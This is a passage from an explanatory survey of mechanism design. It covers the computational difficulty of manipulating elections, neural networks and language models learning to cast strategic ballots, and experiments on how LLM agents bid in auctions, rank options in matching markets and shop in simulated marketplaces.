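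Conversely, a game can be easy without passing the test. *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (Zhang, 2026) describes one in which two players each pick a whole number from 0 to some maximum. Suppose the maximum is 10 and each player receives their own number plus 20 times the other's. Picking 10 is plainly best, since each step up adds 1 whatever the other player does. But picking 10 guarantees only 10, while picking 9 could bring 209, so the best choice isn't obviously dominant.

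### Showing people that honesty is safe

Zhang argues that people can find a dominant strategy by comparing neighbouring choices. Suppose bids are in whole numbers and a bidder with value 10 is considering 13. Bidding 12 instead makes a difference only if the highest rival bid is about 12, in which case winning would lose money. So 12 is better than 13, and for the same reason 11 is better than 12. Each comparison involves a single case, and repeating it leads to an honest bid of 10. An ascending auction prompts bidders to make this comparison at every price, but a sealed-bid auction never does. These prompts might therefore be a second source of the ascending auction's advantage in Li's experiment.

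In a 2022 experiment, Yves Breitmoser and Sebastian Schweighofer-Kodritsch separately tested the features that distinguish an ascending auction from a sealed-bid one. In one treatment, participants submitted sealed bids and then watched a rising price on a clock determine the winner. This auction has the same rules as a second-price auction and isn't obviously strategy-proof, yet according to Zhang it removed about half of the difference in errors between sealed bids and an ascending auction. Letting participants decide as the clock rose, the feature that makes the ascending auction obviously strategy-proof, removed another 12 per cent, which was not statistically significant. Showing them when rivals quit accounted for almost 40 per cent, although this information doesn't affect the best bid when bidders know their own values.

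These figures suggest that presentation and feedback explain much of what Li attributed to obviousness. The reason may be that people compare neighbouring bids, but they may also learn from watching the clock settle their own bids. Zhang acknowledges that the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Asking for one choice at a time also helps in some matching problems that have no obviously strategy-proof solution. Inácio Bó and Rustamdjan Hakimov compared ranked lists with a procedure in which each participant picks one object from a menu, and picks again from a shorter menu if the first object becomes unavailable. Honest play rose from 35 per cent with lists to 55 per cent with menus in a version of top trading cycles that has no obviously strategy-proof procedure. When participants chose in a fixed order of priority, it rose only from 72 to 75 per cent, which could have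 been chance. An obviously strategy-proof procedure reached 98 per cent in that setting, but participants did not end up with better objects than when they picked from menus, so many of the mistakes they made with menus were probably harmless.

Breaking a decision into steps can also create more opportunities for error. In an experiment on rationing a divisible good, Alexander Brown and colleagues repeatedly asked participants whether to stop or to let their share change by one more unit. This procedure was obviously strategy-proof, yet it reached the intended division no more often than asking people how much they wanted. The researchers blamed mistakes that accumulated over the steps.

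Changing only the explanation has been less successful. Yannai Gonczarowski and colleagues told bidders in a second-price auction that rivals' bids set a price and that their own bid decides only whether they buy at that price. This description shows why honest bidding is safe, but Zhang reports that it did not change the rate of honest bidding. Advice from the organisers also requires trust, and participants have sometimes had good reason to withhold it. Before economists redesigned the American residency match, its organisers told students that honest ranking was in their interest, which was false under the algorithm then in use. Li notes that Google made a similar mistake when it began to auction advertising, describing its format as strategy-proof when it in fact rewarded misreporting.

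## Does the difficulty of finding a manipulation protect a system?

Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved that almost every voting rule sometimes rewards a false ballot, but a voter still has to find that ballot. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989), in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, proposed using the difficulty of finding such a ballot as a defence. They wanted a rule under which anyone can quickly work out the winner, but a manipulator would need too long to work out how to vote. They compared this to cryptography, where decoding should be hard without authorisation but easy with it. To be cautious, they assumed the manipulator knows every other ballot.

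### Rules that are easy to manipulate

Many familiar rules offer no such defence. In the earlier Borda election with four candidates, voter 3 ranks them B, A, C, D, and the other two ballots give A 5 points, C 4, B 3 and D none. Bartholdi and colleagues' method finds a ballot that elects B by filling one place at a time:

1. Put B first, which takes B to 6 points.
2. Second place is worth 2 points. It would take A to 7 and C to 6, but D only to 2, so put D second.
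3. Third place is worth 1 point. It would take A to 6, level with B, but C only to 5, so put C third.
4. Put A last, which leaves A on 5.

The result is B, D, C, A, the same false ballot as before. With 20 candidates, the method needs at most 190 such checks, although there are about $2.4\times10^{18}$ possible ballots.

The method gets stuck when every unplaced candidate would stop the favourite from winning if placed next. In that case, no ballot can elect the favourite. On any other ballot, one of those unplaced candidates ranks above the rest of them, so it scores at least as much as it would have if placed next and still stops the favourite from winning. The argument works whenever the highest score wins and ranking a candidate above more of the others never lowers its score. This covers plurality, the Borda count and Copeland's rule, which elects the candidate with the most head-to-head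 wins.

### A rule that is hard to manipulate

Chess federations use a similar score, and some break ties by adding up the scores of the opponents each player has beaten. Bartholdi and colleagues showed that this tie-break can make a manipulation very hard to find. If a ballot gives candidate X an extra win, every candidate who beat X gains a tie-break point, so a voter who helps a harmless candidate may also help a strong rival to their favorite.

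The proof uses an election in which the manipulator's favourite and several rivals have the same number of wins, and each rival is three tie-break points behind the favourite. Some pairs of weaker candidates are tied head to head, so the manipulator's ballot decides who wins each pair. Every rival has beaten three of these weaker candidates, each from a different pair. If all three win their pairs, the rival catches up with the favourite. The manipulator therefore needs a single ballot that makes at least one of the three lose for every rival. But when one member of a pair loses, the other wins, which may help another rival.

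With 30 pairs, there are about a billion combinations, and each extra pair doubles the number. Finding one that works is equivalent to satisfiability, the logic problem of deciding whether a set of variables can each be made true or false so that every condition in a list holds.

Satisfiability is NP-complete. A problem is in the class NP if anyone can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in this class, because a fast method for any of them would give a fast method for all of NP. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as these. John Bartholdi and James Orlin later proved that manipulation is also NP-hard under the single transferable vote. With one winner, this is instant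 runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-place votes and transfers those votes to the voters' next choices.

### Why the hard cases may be rare

Walsh (2011) points out in *Is computational complexity a barrier to manipulation?* that NP-hardness concerns only the worst case. It suggests that no fast method succeeds in every election, but one might still succeed in 99 out of 100. Bartholdi and colleagues accepted this objection but replied that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem has the same weakness. They also accepted that real elections might be too small for the difficulty to matter. With five candidates, a computer can try all 120 possible rankings.

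Conitzer and Sandholm (2006), in *Nonexistence of Voting Rules That Are Usually Hard to Manipulate*, gave a general reason to expect easy cases even when there are many candidates. Their method works as follows:

1. Take any ballot and calculate who would win. Call that candidate X.
2. For each other candidate Y, try a ballot with Y first and X last. Stop when the winner changes.

A voter who knows the other ballots can calculate the winner, X, under any one ballot of their own, then recalculate for each other candidate Y with a ballot that puts Y first and X last. With 20 candidates, this takes at most 20 calculations. It finds every candidate the voter could elect if two conditions hold. First, the voter could elect exactly two candidates. Second, if some ballot would elect Y, then putting Y first and X last at least stops X from winning. Y then wins, because nobody else can. So if a rule's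 winner is easy to calculate and most manipulable elections meet both conditions, the rule cannot usually be hard to manipulate.

The second condition is natural, because ranking a candidate higher is supposed to help it. The first often fails in tiny elections, as in the Borda example, where voter 3 could elect A, B or C. But in a large election, one vote rarely separates the two leading candidates, and it is much rarer for three candidates to be that close.

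Conitzer and Sandholm tested this on common rules by generating 1,000 manipulable elections for each setting. When voters' rankings were noisy versions of one correct ranking of three candidates, the share of elections meeting both conditions approached 100 per cent as the number of voters grew. Even with completely random rankings, it exceeded 70 per cent for every common rule. With five candidates, the share approached 100 per cent for every rule except the single transferable vote, which they attributed partly to their cautious way of counting.

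### How often a random lie succeeds

A voter may not need a clever method at all. Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues (2011), in *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives*, asked how often a voter would gain by submitting a random ranking instead of the true one. They assumed that each voter's true ranking is equally likely to be any order of the candidates, independently of the others. Let $M_i$ be the probability that voter $i$ gains. Suppose also that one would have to change the winner in at least a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all possible elections to turn the rule into a dictatorship or a rule with only two possible winners. Then

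$$\sum_i M_i \ge C\varepsilon^6,$$

where $C$ is a positive constant that doesn't depend on the rule or the number of voters. With $n$ voters, a randomly chosen one therefore succeeds with probability at least $C\varepsilon^6/n$.

The proof starts with a rule under which random lies rarely succeed. Under such a rule, the choice between A and B depends only slightly on where voters rank C, so one can construct a collective ranking that almost meets the conditions of Arrow's impossibility theorem. A quantitative version of that theorem then implies that the original rule was close to a dictatorship or to having only two possible winners.

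With three candidates, a voter can simply try all six rankings, so the result has no bearing on computational difficulty. Larger numbers of candidates took longer. Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2009), in *The Geometry of Manipulation*, proved a similar theorem for four or more candidates, but only for rules that treat all candidates alike. Mossel and Rácz (2011), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, removed that restriction. They considered a randomly chosen voter who randomly shuffles four neighbouring candidates on the ballot. With $k$ candidates, where $k$ is at least four, the probability of a profitable shuffle is at least

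$$\frac{\varepsilon^{15}}{10^{41}\,n^{68}\,k^{167}}.$$

For ten voters, four candidates and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the guaranteed success rate is less than 1 in $10^{224}$, which is useless as a forecast. Mossel and Rácz say that their bounds are not tight and that they didn't try to optimise them. The bound matters theoretically because it shrinks only polynomially as the numbers of voters and candidates grow. For a defence based on computational hardness, the chance of success should ideally shrink exponentially.

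The theorems also do not entirely rule out that defence. Real voters' rankings are not uniformly random, and Friedgut and colleagues note that a few voters might account for most of the successful lies. Opportunities can also become rarer as the electorate grows. Under plurality voting with $n$ voters, the share of elections that any one voter could manipulate shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt n$.

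### When the manipulator doesn't know the other ballots

The results so far assume that the manipulator knows everyone else's ballots and can test a false one against them. Conitzer, Sandholm and Lang produced what they believed were the first results on how hard manipulation is for someone who is uncertain about the other votes. Uncertainty also makes lying risky, however much computing power the manipulator has.

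Suppose voter 3 in the Borda election submits the false ballot B, D, C, A, but the other two voters rank the candidates A, D, B, C and D, A, B, C. D, voter 3's last choice, wins with 7 points, whereas an honest ballot would have elected A with 7 points. If voter 3 values B at 1, A at 0.6 and D at 0, voter 3 gains 0.4 by lying in the original election and loses 0.6 by lying in this one. Lying is worthwhile only if the original election is more than 1.5 times as likely as this one.

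Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2025), in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, tested how well neural networks could make such decisions. They trained more than 100,000 networks of 26 sizes to vote in elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. Each network received one voter's values for the candidates and one of six kinds of information about how everyone would vote if they were honest:

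- who would win;
- the order of the candidates by first-place votes;
- the number of first-place votes for each candidate;
- which candidate in each pair a majority prefers;
- the order of those majorities by size;
- the exact size of each majority.

The network then chose one of the possible rankings of the candidates (720 if there are six candidates). Training rewarded it for choosing a ranking that was best given the full set of ballots, which was not part of its input. Holliday and colleagues measured the network's profit as the voter's average gain over honest voting, divided by the difference between the voter's values for the best and worst candidates. If a voter values three candidates at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, electing the second instead of the third gives a profit of 0.5. For comparison, they calculated the profit of an ideal manipulator who knows every ballot and always submits the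 ranking with the best result.

They generated elections in three ways. In the first, every voter's values were random. In the second, voters' rankings varied around a common one. In the third, a spatial model, voters and candidates had positions on a plane and voters preferred nearby candidates. The table summarises the results for the eight rules.

| Rule | Who wins | Result against the networks |
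|---|---|---|
| Plurality | The candidate with the most first places | Highly manipulable |
| Borda | The candidate with the most points | Highly manipulable, even by fairly small networks |
| Black's | The candidate who beats every other head to head, or the Borda winner if there is none | Shares much of Borda's weakness |
| Instant runoff | The last candidate left after repeated elimination | Quite resistant |
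| Nanson | The candidate left after repeatedly removing those with below-average Borda scores | Manipulable, except in the spatial model |
| Minimax | The candidate whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest | Among the most resistant |
| Split Cycle | Any candidate still undefeated after the narrowest victory in each majority cycle is ignored | Among the most resistant |
| Stable Voting | A Split Cycle winner, chosen by a further procedure if there are several | Barely manipulable with 11 voters, more so with 10 |

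In the first two kinds of election, large enough networks learned to profit from manipulation under all eight rules using only information about which candidate a majority preferred in each pair. Adding the exact size of the majorities helped much only under Borda and Black's. In the spatial model, even the best networks couldn't profit under Minimax, Nanson or Split Cycle.

The ranking of the rules depends on what the manipulator knows. Instant runoff is more vulnerable than some other rules to the ideal manipulator, but it resisted the networks well. Its resistance varied with the kind of information, though. Networks that were given only the winner under honest voting earned 30 to 40 per cent of the ideal manipulator's profit under instant runoff. Under Minimax and Split Cycle, the same information produced almost no profit, or a loss.

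Worst-case hardness predicted these results poorly. Manipulating Nanson's rule to elect a chosen candidate is NP-hard when the number of candidates can grow, yet networks learned to benefit from manipulating it. Adding candidates did make the networks less effective relative to the ideal manipulator, whose gain increased. The method couldn't handle more than six candidates, and only one voter in each election was strategic.

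### Language models as voters

A language model can attempt a manipulation without training on thousands of elections, because someone can describe the rule and the ballots to it in words. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this, with 600 elections that each have five voters and three to five candidates. The model receives the other four ballots, its assigned preferences and the tie-breaking order. A program tries every ballot the model could submit to determine whether a profitable lie exists and which lies are best. In half the elections, no lie can help.

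One example uses plurality voting with three voters, with ties going to A. The model's assigned ranking is C, B, A. One of the other voters puts A first, and the other puts B first. An honest vote for C leads to a three-way tie, which A wins. A vote for B elects B, which is above A in the model's assigned ranking.

The design includes four prompts: an instruction to vote honestly, an instruction to get the best possible winner, a reminder that honest voting matters, and one that addresses the model as an expert in voting theory. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues predict that models will find more profitable lies when told to seek the best winner than when told to be honest, and still more when addressed as experts. They also expect the reminder about honesty to reduce pointless lies compared with the instruction to seek the best winner. They report no results from language models, and they say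 that no peer-reviewed study had measured how often models succeed at this task.

The paper reports that a voter who chooses a ballot at random finds a profitable lie in 22 per cent of the elections where one exists.

| Rule | Chance that a random ballot is profitable, when some ballot is |
|---|---|
| Instant runoff | 29.9% |
| Plurality | 26.9% |
| Copeland | 21.7% |
| Approval (voters approve any number of candidates) | 18.7% |
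| Borda | 12.8% |

Instant runoff, a classic example of a rule that is NP-hard to manipulate, is the easiest of the five rules to exploit by guessing in these small elections. Borda is the hardest to exploit this way, although neural networks exploited it easily. The figures don't measure how often manipulation is possible under each rule.

When no lie can help, the random voter still submits a dishonest ballot 93 per cent of the time, because most possible ballots are dishonest. A model that often departs from its assigned preferences may therefore be making mistakes rather than voting strategically. *Learning How to Vote with Principles* (Hornischer and Terzopoulou, 2025) describes an earlier experiment by Joshua Yang and colleagues in which the order of the options, and even the models' assigned ID numbers, seemed to affect how models such as GPT-4 voted.

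An AI agent that can run code could use the benchmark's own method and test at most 120 ballots instead of reasoning through such an election.

### What still protects an election

It is difficult to make a manipulator's calculation harder without damaging the election. Conitzer and Sandholm considered rules under which even the winner is hard to calculate. But officials would need a practical way to find the winner, and a manipulator could use it too. They also mention a rule that ignores any ballot without the solution to a hard factoring problem. This rule would be hard to manipulate, but it would also ignore honest voters who couldn't solve the problem.

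A large electorate protects a system better, because a single voter can rarely change the result, however much computing power they have. Small committees and small groups of AI agents that vote on joint decisions lack this protection.

Keeping ballots secret until the count also helps, although computation can make up for some of the missing information. A manipulator who knows only the order of the candidates by first-place votes can simulate many elections, keep those that match that order, and choose the ballot that does best on average. Holliday and colleagues consider this feasible. A manipulator who knows the exact size of every majority may need a huge number of simulations to find enough matches. A patient manipulator might therefore do better than the study's networks did, so a rule that resisted the networks is not necessarily safe.

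But simulation cannot identify which of the matching elections is the real one. If the same false ballot would elect B in some of them and D in others, casting it is still a gamble. A designer can preserve this uncertainty by withholding detailed polls as well as ballots, especially polls that show which candidate a majority prefers in each pair. If the likely winner will become known anyway, Minimax and Split Cycle are safer choices than instant runoff.

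## How do AI agents behave under rules built for rational participants?

Under a strategy-proof rule, an AI agent can't gain by lying, but it still has to recognize that honesty is best. Many people fail to recognize this, and so do language models, but the models' errors differ from people's and depend heavily on the model and on how the designer words the rules.

### Bidding below value

Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, had four older language models bid in second-price auctions with three bidders. Each bidder's value was a whole number of dollars from 0 to 49, each equally likely. Each agent wrote a short plan and then submitted a sealed bid. In a second set of auctions, the price rose in steps of 50 cents, and each agent chose at every price whether to stay or quit, without learning when its rivals quit.

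The table shows the average difference between an agent's bid (or the price at which it quit) and its value. The last two columns describe the plans that came with the sealed bids.

| Model | Sealed bid | Ascending price | Planned to bid below value | Worried about overpaying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −\$0.5 | −\$0.1 | 54% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −\$1.6 | −\$1.2 | 88% | 23% |
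| GPT-4o | −\$3.3 | −\$0.5 | 61% | 45% |
| Gemma 3 27B | −\$5.3 | −\$0.3 | 4% | 89% |

All four models bid too little on average, whereas people in the same kind of auction tend to bid too much. These averages understate the size of the errors because bids above and below the value cancel out. Claude's sealed bids missed its value by about \$2 on average, but the average deviation after this cancellation was only 50 cents.

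The ascending auction is obviously strategy-proof, and it helped all four models, as it helps people. Losing agents quit within about \$1.16 of their value on average, and none stayed in much past it. The improvement cannot come from extra information, because the agents did not see their rivals' behaviour.

The plans explain many of the sealed-bid errors. The most common plan was to bid just below the value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense in a first-price auction but not in a second-price one. GPT-4o also bid under first-price and third-price rules, and it took much the same approach under all three, although they call for different bids. Under each rule, it planned to bid below its value in 60 to 68 per cent of cases, and its bids averaged between 82 and 88 per cent of its value.

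Like the overbidding common among people, underbidding of this size costs the bidder little. A bidder that values the item at \$40 but bids \$35 against two honest rivals reduces its expected profit of about \$8.90 by only about 38 cents. But when it loses the item because of the lower bid, the item goes to someone who values it less.

### Text that helps and text that harms

A designer who cannot replace a sealed bid with a rising price can still explain the rules differently. Zhu and colleagues tested this in the auctions and in a school match that used deferred acceptance, with four students and four one-seat schools. The prompt gave each agent its student's true ranking, which the agent only had to copy, and the schools that most applicants seemed to favour. On average, the agents put 4.2 per cent of the pairs of schools in the wrong order.

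A short explanation in the prompt of why honesty is safe almost eliminated these errors. The explanation was that rejections "only redirect, never eliminate", and that a ranking affects the order in which schools consider a student but not whether they do. The table compares this with other additions to the prompt.

| Text added to the rules | Average deviation of sealed bids | Pairs of schools in the wrong order |
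|---|---|---|
| None | −\$2.67 | 4.2% |
| Why honesty is safe | −\$1.53 | 0.2% |
| The possible outcomes, laid out as branches | −\$1.13 | 1.7% |
| "What will you do if your first choice rejects you?" | Not tested | 7.8% |
| The same question for the first two rejections | Not tested | 5.1% |
| "What will the others do?" | −\$3.04 | 5.1% |
| "What do the others think you will do?" | −\$3.47 | 9.1% |
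| An instruction to be averse to risk | −\$4.71 | About 19% |

The wording in quotation marks paraphrases the prompts. The two helpful texts gave the agents relevant facts about the rules. In the auction, both included the fact that a bid determines whether the bidder wins but not what it pays. The harmful questions drew the agents' attention to things that don't affect the best choice under a strategy-proof rule. Zhu and colleagues suspect that thinking about rejections or rivals gave the agents reasons to second-guess an honest answer. The effect varied widely between models. Asking each agent what the others thought it would do raised Gemma's error rate in the school match from 2.6 to 14.3 per cent but slightly lowered Gemini's.

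In a second-price auction, bidding one's true value is a dominant strategy even for a cautious bidder. An owner who tells an AI agent to be careful may therefore get lower bids that offer no extra protection.

The evidence that the two helpful texts improve bidding is weaker than the evidence that the ascending auction helps. Each text reduced the size of bidding errors by a statistically significant amount when tested on its own, but neither reduction was significant at the usual 5 per cent threshold once Zhu and colleagues corrected for having tested 20 changes to the prompt.

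They also tested an obviously strategy-proof version of the school match, which is possible for the particular priorities they used. It asked students one at a time whether a given school was their favourite among those remaining. GPT-4o and Gemini made no errors, Gemma made 3 in 210 decisions, and Claude made 16 in 194, even though the answer was in the prompt. These figures count wrong answers to single questions, while errors in a full ranking are counted as misordered pairs, so comparing them cannot show whether the procedure works better than a full ranking.

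### Better bids without better explanations

In these auctions, an agent's plans would have been a misleading guide to whether it had understood the rules. The description of why honesty is safe reduced the average size of bidding errors from \$3.20 to \$1.95, yet none of the 600 plans written after it repeated its central point. The plans also mentioned the correct payment rule no more often than before.

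Prompting agents to consider the worst case for every bid raised the share of plans that discussed worst cases from 2 to 43 per cent, but the average error barely changed, from \$3.24 to \$3.07. Agents that discussed the worst case made errors just as large as those that didn't.

When an agent stated a sum in its plan, it almost always bid very close to that sum. But the plans gave little sign of why some agents chose better bids.

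Zhu and colleagues measured the plans' content mainly by searching for key phrases, which can miss an idea that is worded differently. Another language model judged a sample of the plans and found that only 2.7 per cent explained why honest bidding is safe. The plans were about 70 words long and may not reflect the computation that produced the bid, so the models may have used the description without mentioning it. A designer who wants to know if an explanation works therefore has to check the bids.

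### More capable models

Zhu and colleagues chose models that still made enough mistakes to study. They also ran the sealed-bid auction with GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Under the standard rules, these models' bids differed from their values by an average of only 3 cents, which left the helpful texts nothing to improve. Many of the models' plans contained a formal argument that honest bidding is a dominant strategy.

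But rewording the rule ended this near-perfect record. In the new wording, the highest rival bid sets a "price to win", and a bidder who exceeds this price wins and pays it. This is the same second-price rule without the words "second-highest". Claude Sonnet 5 had bid its exact value but now missed it by an average of \$8.70, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's average error rose from 12 cents to \$2.24. The two GPT-5 models were unaffected.

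Sonnet 5's plans explain the error. In 145 of them, it correctly derived the equilibrium of a first-price auction, which was the wrong problem. In that equilibrium, each of three bidders bids two-thirds of its value. With an average value of \$24.50, that means bidding about \$8 below value.

Gonczarowski and colleagues found that a similar description also failed to make people bid more honestly, but it did not harm their bidding like this. The result for AI agents suggests that some capable models rely on recognising a familiar auction from its usual description. A designer who rewrites the rules to make them clearer should therefore test the new text on the agents that will use it.

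### Matching by rules and by negotiation

If agents can talk easily, they might not need a central mechanism. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) compared five central matching rules with free negotiation. Each market had five applicants and five places, and every agent knew everyone's preferences. The agents ran on GPT-5.2 or Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one form of negotiation, agents met in random pairs each round, and in the other, applicants chose whom to approach. Negotiations lasted at most 30 rounds. Under the central rules, each applicant just submitted a ranking.

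Three of the five rules were deferred acceptance, the Boston mechanism and one that let applicants choose in a random order. The other two try to repair a weakness of deferred acceptance. To see this weakness, suppose three job seekers, Dev, Eve and Finn, apply to companies X, Y and Z, which have one job each.

| Job seeker | Preferences | | Company | Priorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dev | Y, X, Z | | X | Dev, Finn, Eve |
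| Eve | X, Y, Z | | Y | Eve, Dev, Finn |
| Finn | X, Z, Y | | Z | Finn, Dev, Eve |

Under deferred acceptance, Eve and Finn both apply to X, which holds Finn and rejects Eve. Eve then applies to Y and displaces Dev. Dev applies to X and displaces Finn, who ends up at Z. Dev and Eve both get their second choice. They would like to swap, and Finn would lose nothing if they did.

Top trading cycles finds this swap. Each job seeker points to their favourite company with a job left, and each company points to the remaining job seeker with the highest priority there. As when people exchange goods they own, job seekers in a closed loop get the jobs they are pointing to and leave, and the rest point again.

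In the example, Dev points to Y, Y points to Eve, Eve points to X and X points to Dev. This loop gives Dev and Eve their first choices, and Finn then gets Z. The result is efficient for the job seekers, so no change could help one of them without hurting another. But it is not stable, because Finn prefers X to Z and X gives Finn priority over Eve, so Finn and X would rather match with each other.

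The procedure is strategy-proof for job seekers because nobody loses by pointing to their favourite first. If a job seeker could get a job now by closing a loop, the others in that chain cannot leave without that person, so the job will still be available later.

The fifth rule, efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance, reaches the same result differently. Finn's application to X caused Eve's rejection but did not benefit Finn in the end, so the rule removes that application and runs deferred acceptance again. This rule is not strategy-proof.

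Hoshino and colleagues ran 100 trials for each combination of rule, model, set of preferences and setting. The table gives the share of trials in which the result was stable or efficient for applicants.

| How the agents matched | Stable | Efficient |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiation in random pairs | At most 60% | At most 46% |
| Negotiation with chosen partners | Mostly below 70% | Mostly below 70% |
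| Deferred acceptance | At least 86% | Depends on the preferences |
| Choosing in random order | Depends on the preferences | At least 99% |
| Top trading cycles | Depends on the preferences | Mostly 80–100%, but below 50% in some job markets |

Negotiation with chosen partners produced stable matches in 99 or 100 per cent of trials in three combinations. With one set of preferences, GPT-5.2's matches were efficient in 84 to 93 per cent of trials. Negotiation was much less reliable with other preferences, so a designer could not count on it.

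### Honesty in matching

The agents were much more honest than people under deferred acceptance and its efficiency-adjusted version, where a direct comparison was possible. Hoshino and colleagues reused the instructions and preferences from Claudia Cerrone and colleagues' experiment with human participants. The human figures for choosing in random order come from other experiments with different instructions, so they are not directly comparable.

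| Rule | Strategy-proof? | Honest rankings by agents | Honest rankings by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | 95% | About 55% |
| Efficiency-adjusted version | No | 87% | About 70% |
| Choosing in random order | Yes | 99–100% | 40–60% |

The AI agents were more honest under deferred acceptance, as theory predicts, but people were more honest under the efficiency-adjusted version, even though only that version can reward lying.

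The agents also commonly misreported their preferences under the Boston mechanism, and those who did usually got a place at least as good as the one they would have got if everyone had been honest. Under the efficiency-adjusted mechanism, misreporting often backfired. The agents may have misunderstood the more complicated rule or tried to be too clever, but the experiment could not show which.

Top trading cycles is strategy-proof, and in many experiments people have been more honest under it than under deferred acceptance. But Gemini's agents were honest under it only about 70 to 90 per cent of the time, less often than under the efficiency-adjusted version of deferred acceptance, which rewards some lies. GPT-5.2's agents were honest more often under top trading cycles than under the efficiency-adjusted version, but usually less often than under deferred acceptance. Top trading cycles is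 always efficient when rankings are honest, but because of these needless lies it sometimes gave an efficient result in fewer than half the trials.

The way the market was described also made a difference, although theory gives no reason why it should. Hoshino and colleagues presented the same rules and preferences as a job market, as high-school admissions or as the allocation of nursery places. Across all the matching methods, results were efficient in 60 per cent of the job-market trials and 67 per cent of the trials in each of the other two settings. GPT-5.2's agents in particular misreported more in the job market.

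The high rates of honesty may partly reflect the models' training data. Some agents' reasoning named the mechanism or its dominant strategy, although neither was in the prompts. Hoshino and colleagues suggest that designers publish explanations of their rules so that future models learn them. This could help with established rules, but researchers have published analyses of deferred acceptance for decades, so an agent's honesty under it is weak evidence of how the agent would act under a new rule.

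### Shopping for an owner

Most commerce does not offer a strategy-proof choice. A buyer's agent has to find sellers, compare their offers and decide when to stop looking. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulates a market to study how agents do this. Customers' agents search for businesses, such as Mexican restaurants or building contractors, and ask about their services. Businesses' agents reply and make proposals, and the customer's agent chooses one and pays.

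The best models came close to the greatest possible welfare when the search system worked ideally, but performance fell sharply as the market grew. Every model strongly favoured the first proposal it received. According to Bansal and colleagues, this made responding quickly worth 10 to 30 times as much to a seller as offering better quality. They also tested whether sellers could manipulate customers' agents and report vulnerabilities across the models.

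An agent's preference for the first proposal harms buyers in two ways. If three sellers' offers would give a customer gains of 8, 5 and 2, and arrive in random order, an agent that always takes the first gains the customer 5 on average, while the best offer would give 8. The preference also gives sellers a reason to spend money on speed instead of better offers. A platform could remove the reward for speed by collecting proposals for a fixed time and delivering them together in random order. The agent might still favour whichever proposal it read first, but sellers could no longer get that position by answering faster.

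### Lying to one's own agent

When an agent bids for someone, a strategy-proof auction guarantees that the agent does best by bidding the value its owner gave it. In a single auction, the owner should give the agent the true value, because any other value could only lead to a worse bid. But many agents bid in the same kind of auction thousands of times, for example to buy advertising, and learn from the results. Yoav Kolumbus and Noam Nisan showed in 2022 that an owner can then gain by lying to its own agent, even in a second-price auction.

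In a simplified example, owner A values an advertising slot at 10 and owner B values it at 6. A's agent chooses between bids of 4 and 10, and B's agent chooses between 2 and 6. Each agent starts by making each bid half the time. After every auction, it uses the value its owner gave it to work out what each bid would have earned, and becomes more likely to make the better one.

- A's agent learns to bid 10, because a bid of 4 loses whenever B's agent bids 6.
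- B's agent learns that 6 is better than 2, but only from auctions in which A's agent bids 4.
- Once A's agent always bids 10, B's agent loses whatever it bids. It has nothing more to learn, so it goes on bidding 2 some of the time, and A then pays 2 instead of 6.

If A's owner exaggerates the value of the slot, A's agent registers a higher profit from bidding 10 and switches sooner. B's agent then has less time to learn, and A pays less on average.

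The effect is easy to calculate when learning proceeds in small steps. Let $V$ be the value that A's owner reports, $x$ the probability that A's agent bids 4, and $y$ the probability that B's agent bids 2. The quantity $y^{V-6}(1-x)^2$ then stays constant. Since $x$ and $y$ both start at 1/2 and $x$ falls to zero, $y$ ends at

$$y = 2^{-(V-4)/(V-6)}.$$

| Value A's owner reports | How often B's agent ends up bidding 2 | Average price | A's true average profit |
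|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 25% | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 10 (the truth) | 35% | 4.59 | 5.41 |
| 20 | 45% | 4.19 | 5.81 |

Neither agent has failed, and the second-price rule works as promised in each auction. Once A's agent always bids 10, B's agent could not earn more with any other bid, and no bid by A's agent would do better than 10 against the bids it faces. A's owner gains because its report changes how B's agent bids later, and the rule's guarantee covers only a single auction. Exaggerating would be risky if B's agent could bid more than 10, because A's agent might then win at a price above the slot's true value.

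Kolumbus and Nisan found the opposite in repeated first-price auctions, where owners do best to tell their agents the truth. A's agent learns to bid just enough to beat B's agent, which is willing to bid almost up to its reported value of 6. So the owner who reports the higher value wins and pays about the value the other reported, as in a second-price auction. These results concern simple learning algorithms that receive a single number, and an agent that takes instructions in ordinary language may respond differently.

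Owners also choose which agent to use, and Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025) point out in *Position* that this choice is itself a game. In their hypothetical example, two owners' agents negotiate a contract. Each owner can use a strong, expensive model or a cheap one, and the second owner can also strengthen its bargaining position by adding a tool that looks up market prices.

| Owner 1's model | Owner 2's model | Price tool | Payoffs | Total |
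|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong | No | 3.91 and 4.23 | 8.14 |
| Cheap | Cheap | Yes | 3.90 and 3.90 | 7.80 |
| Cheap | Cheap | No | 4.62 and 3.85 | 8.47 |

Whatever the other owner does, owner 1 does better with the cheap model, and owner 2 does better with the cheap model and the tool. They therefore end up in the second row, although both would prefer the first. If the platform bans the tool, both still choose the cheap model and the total rises to 8.47, but owner 2 is slightly worse off than before the ban.

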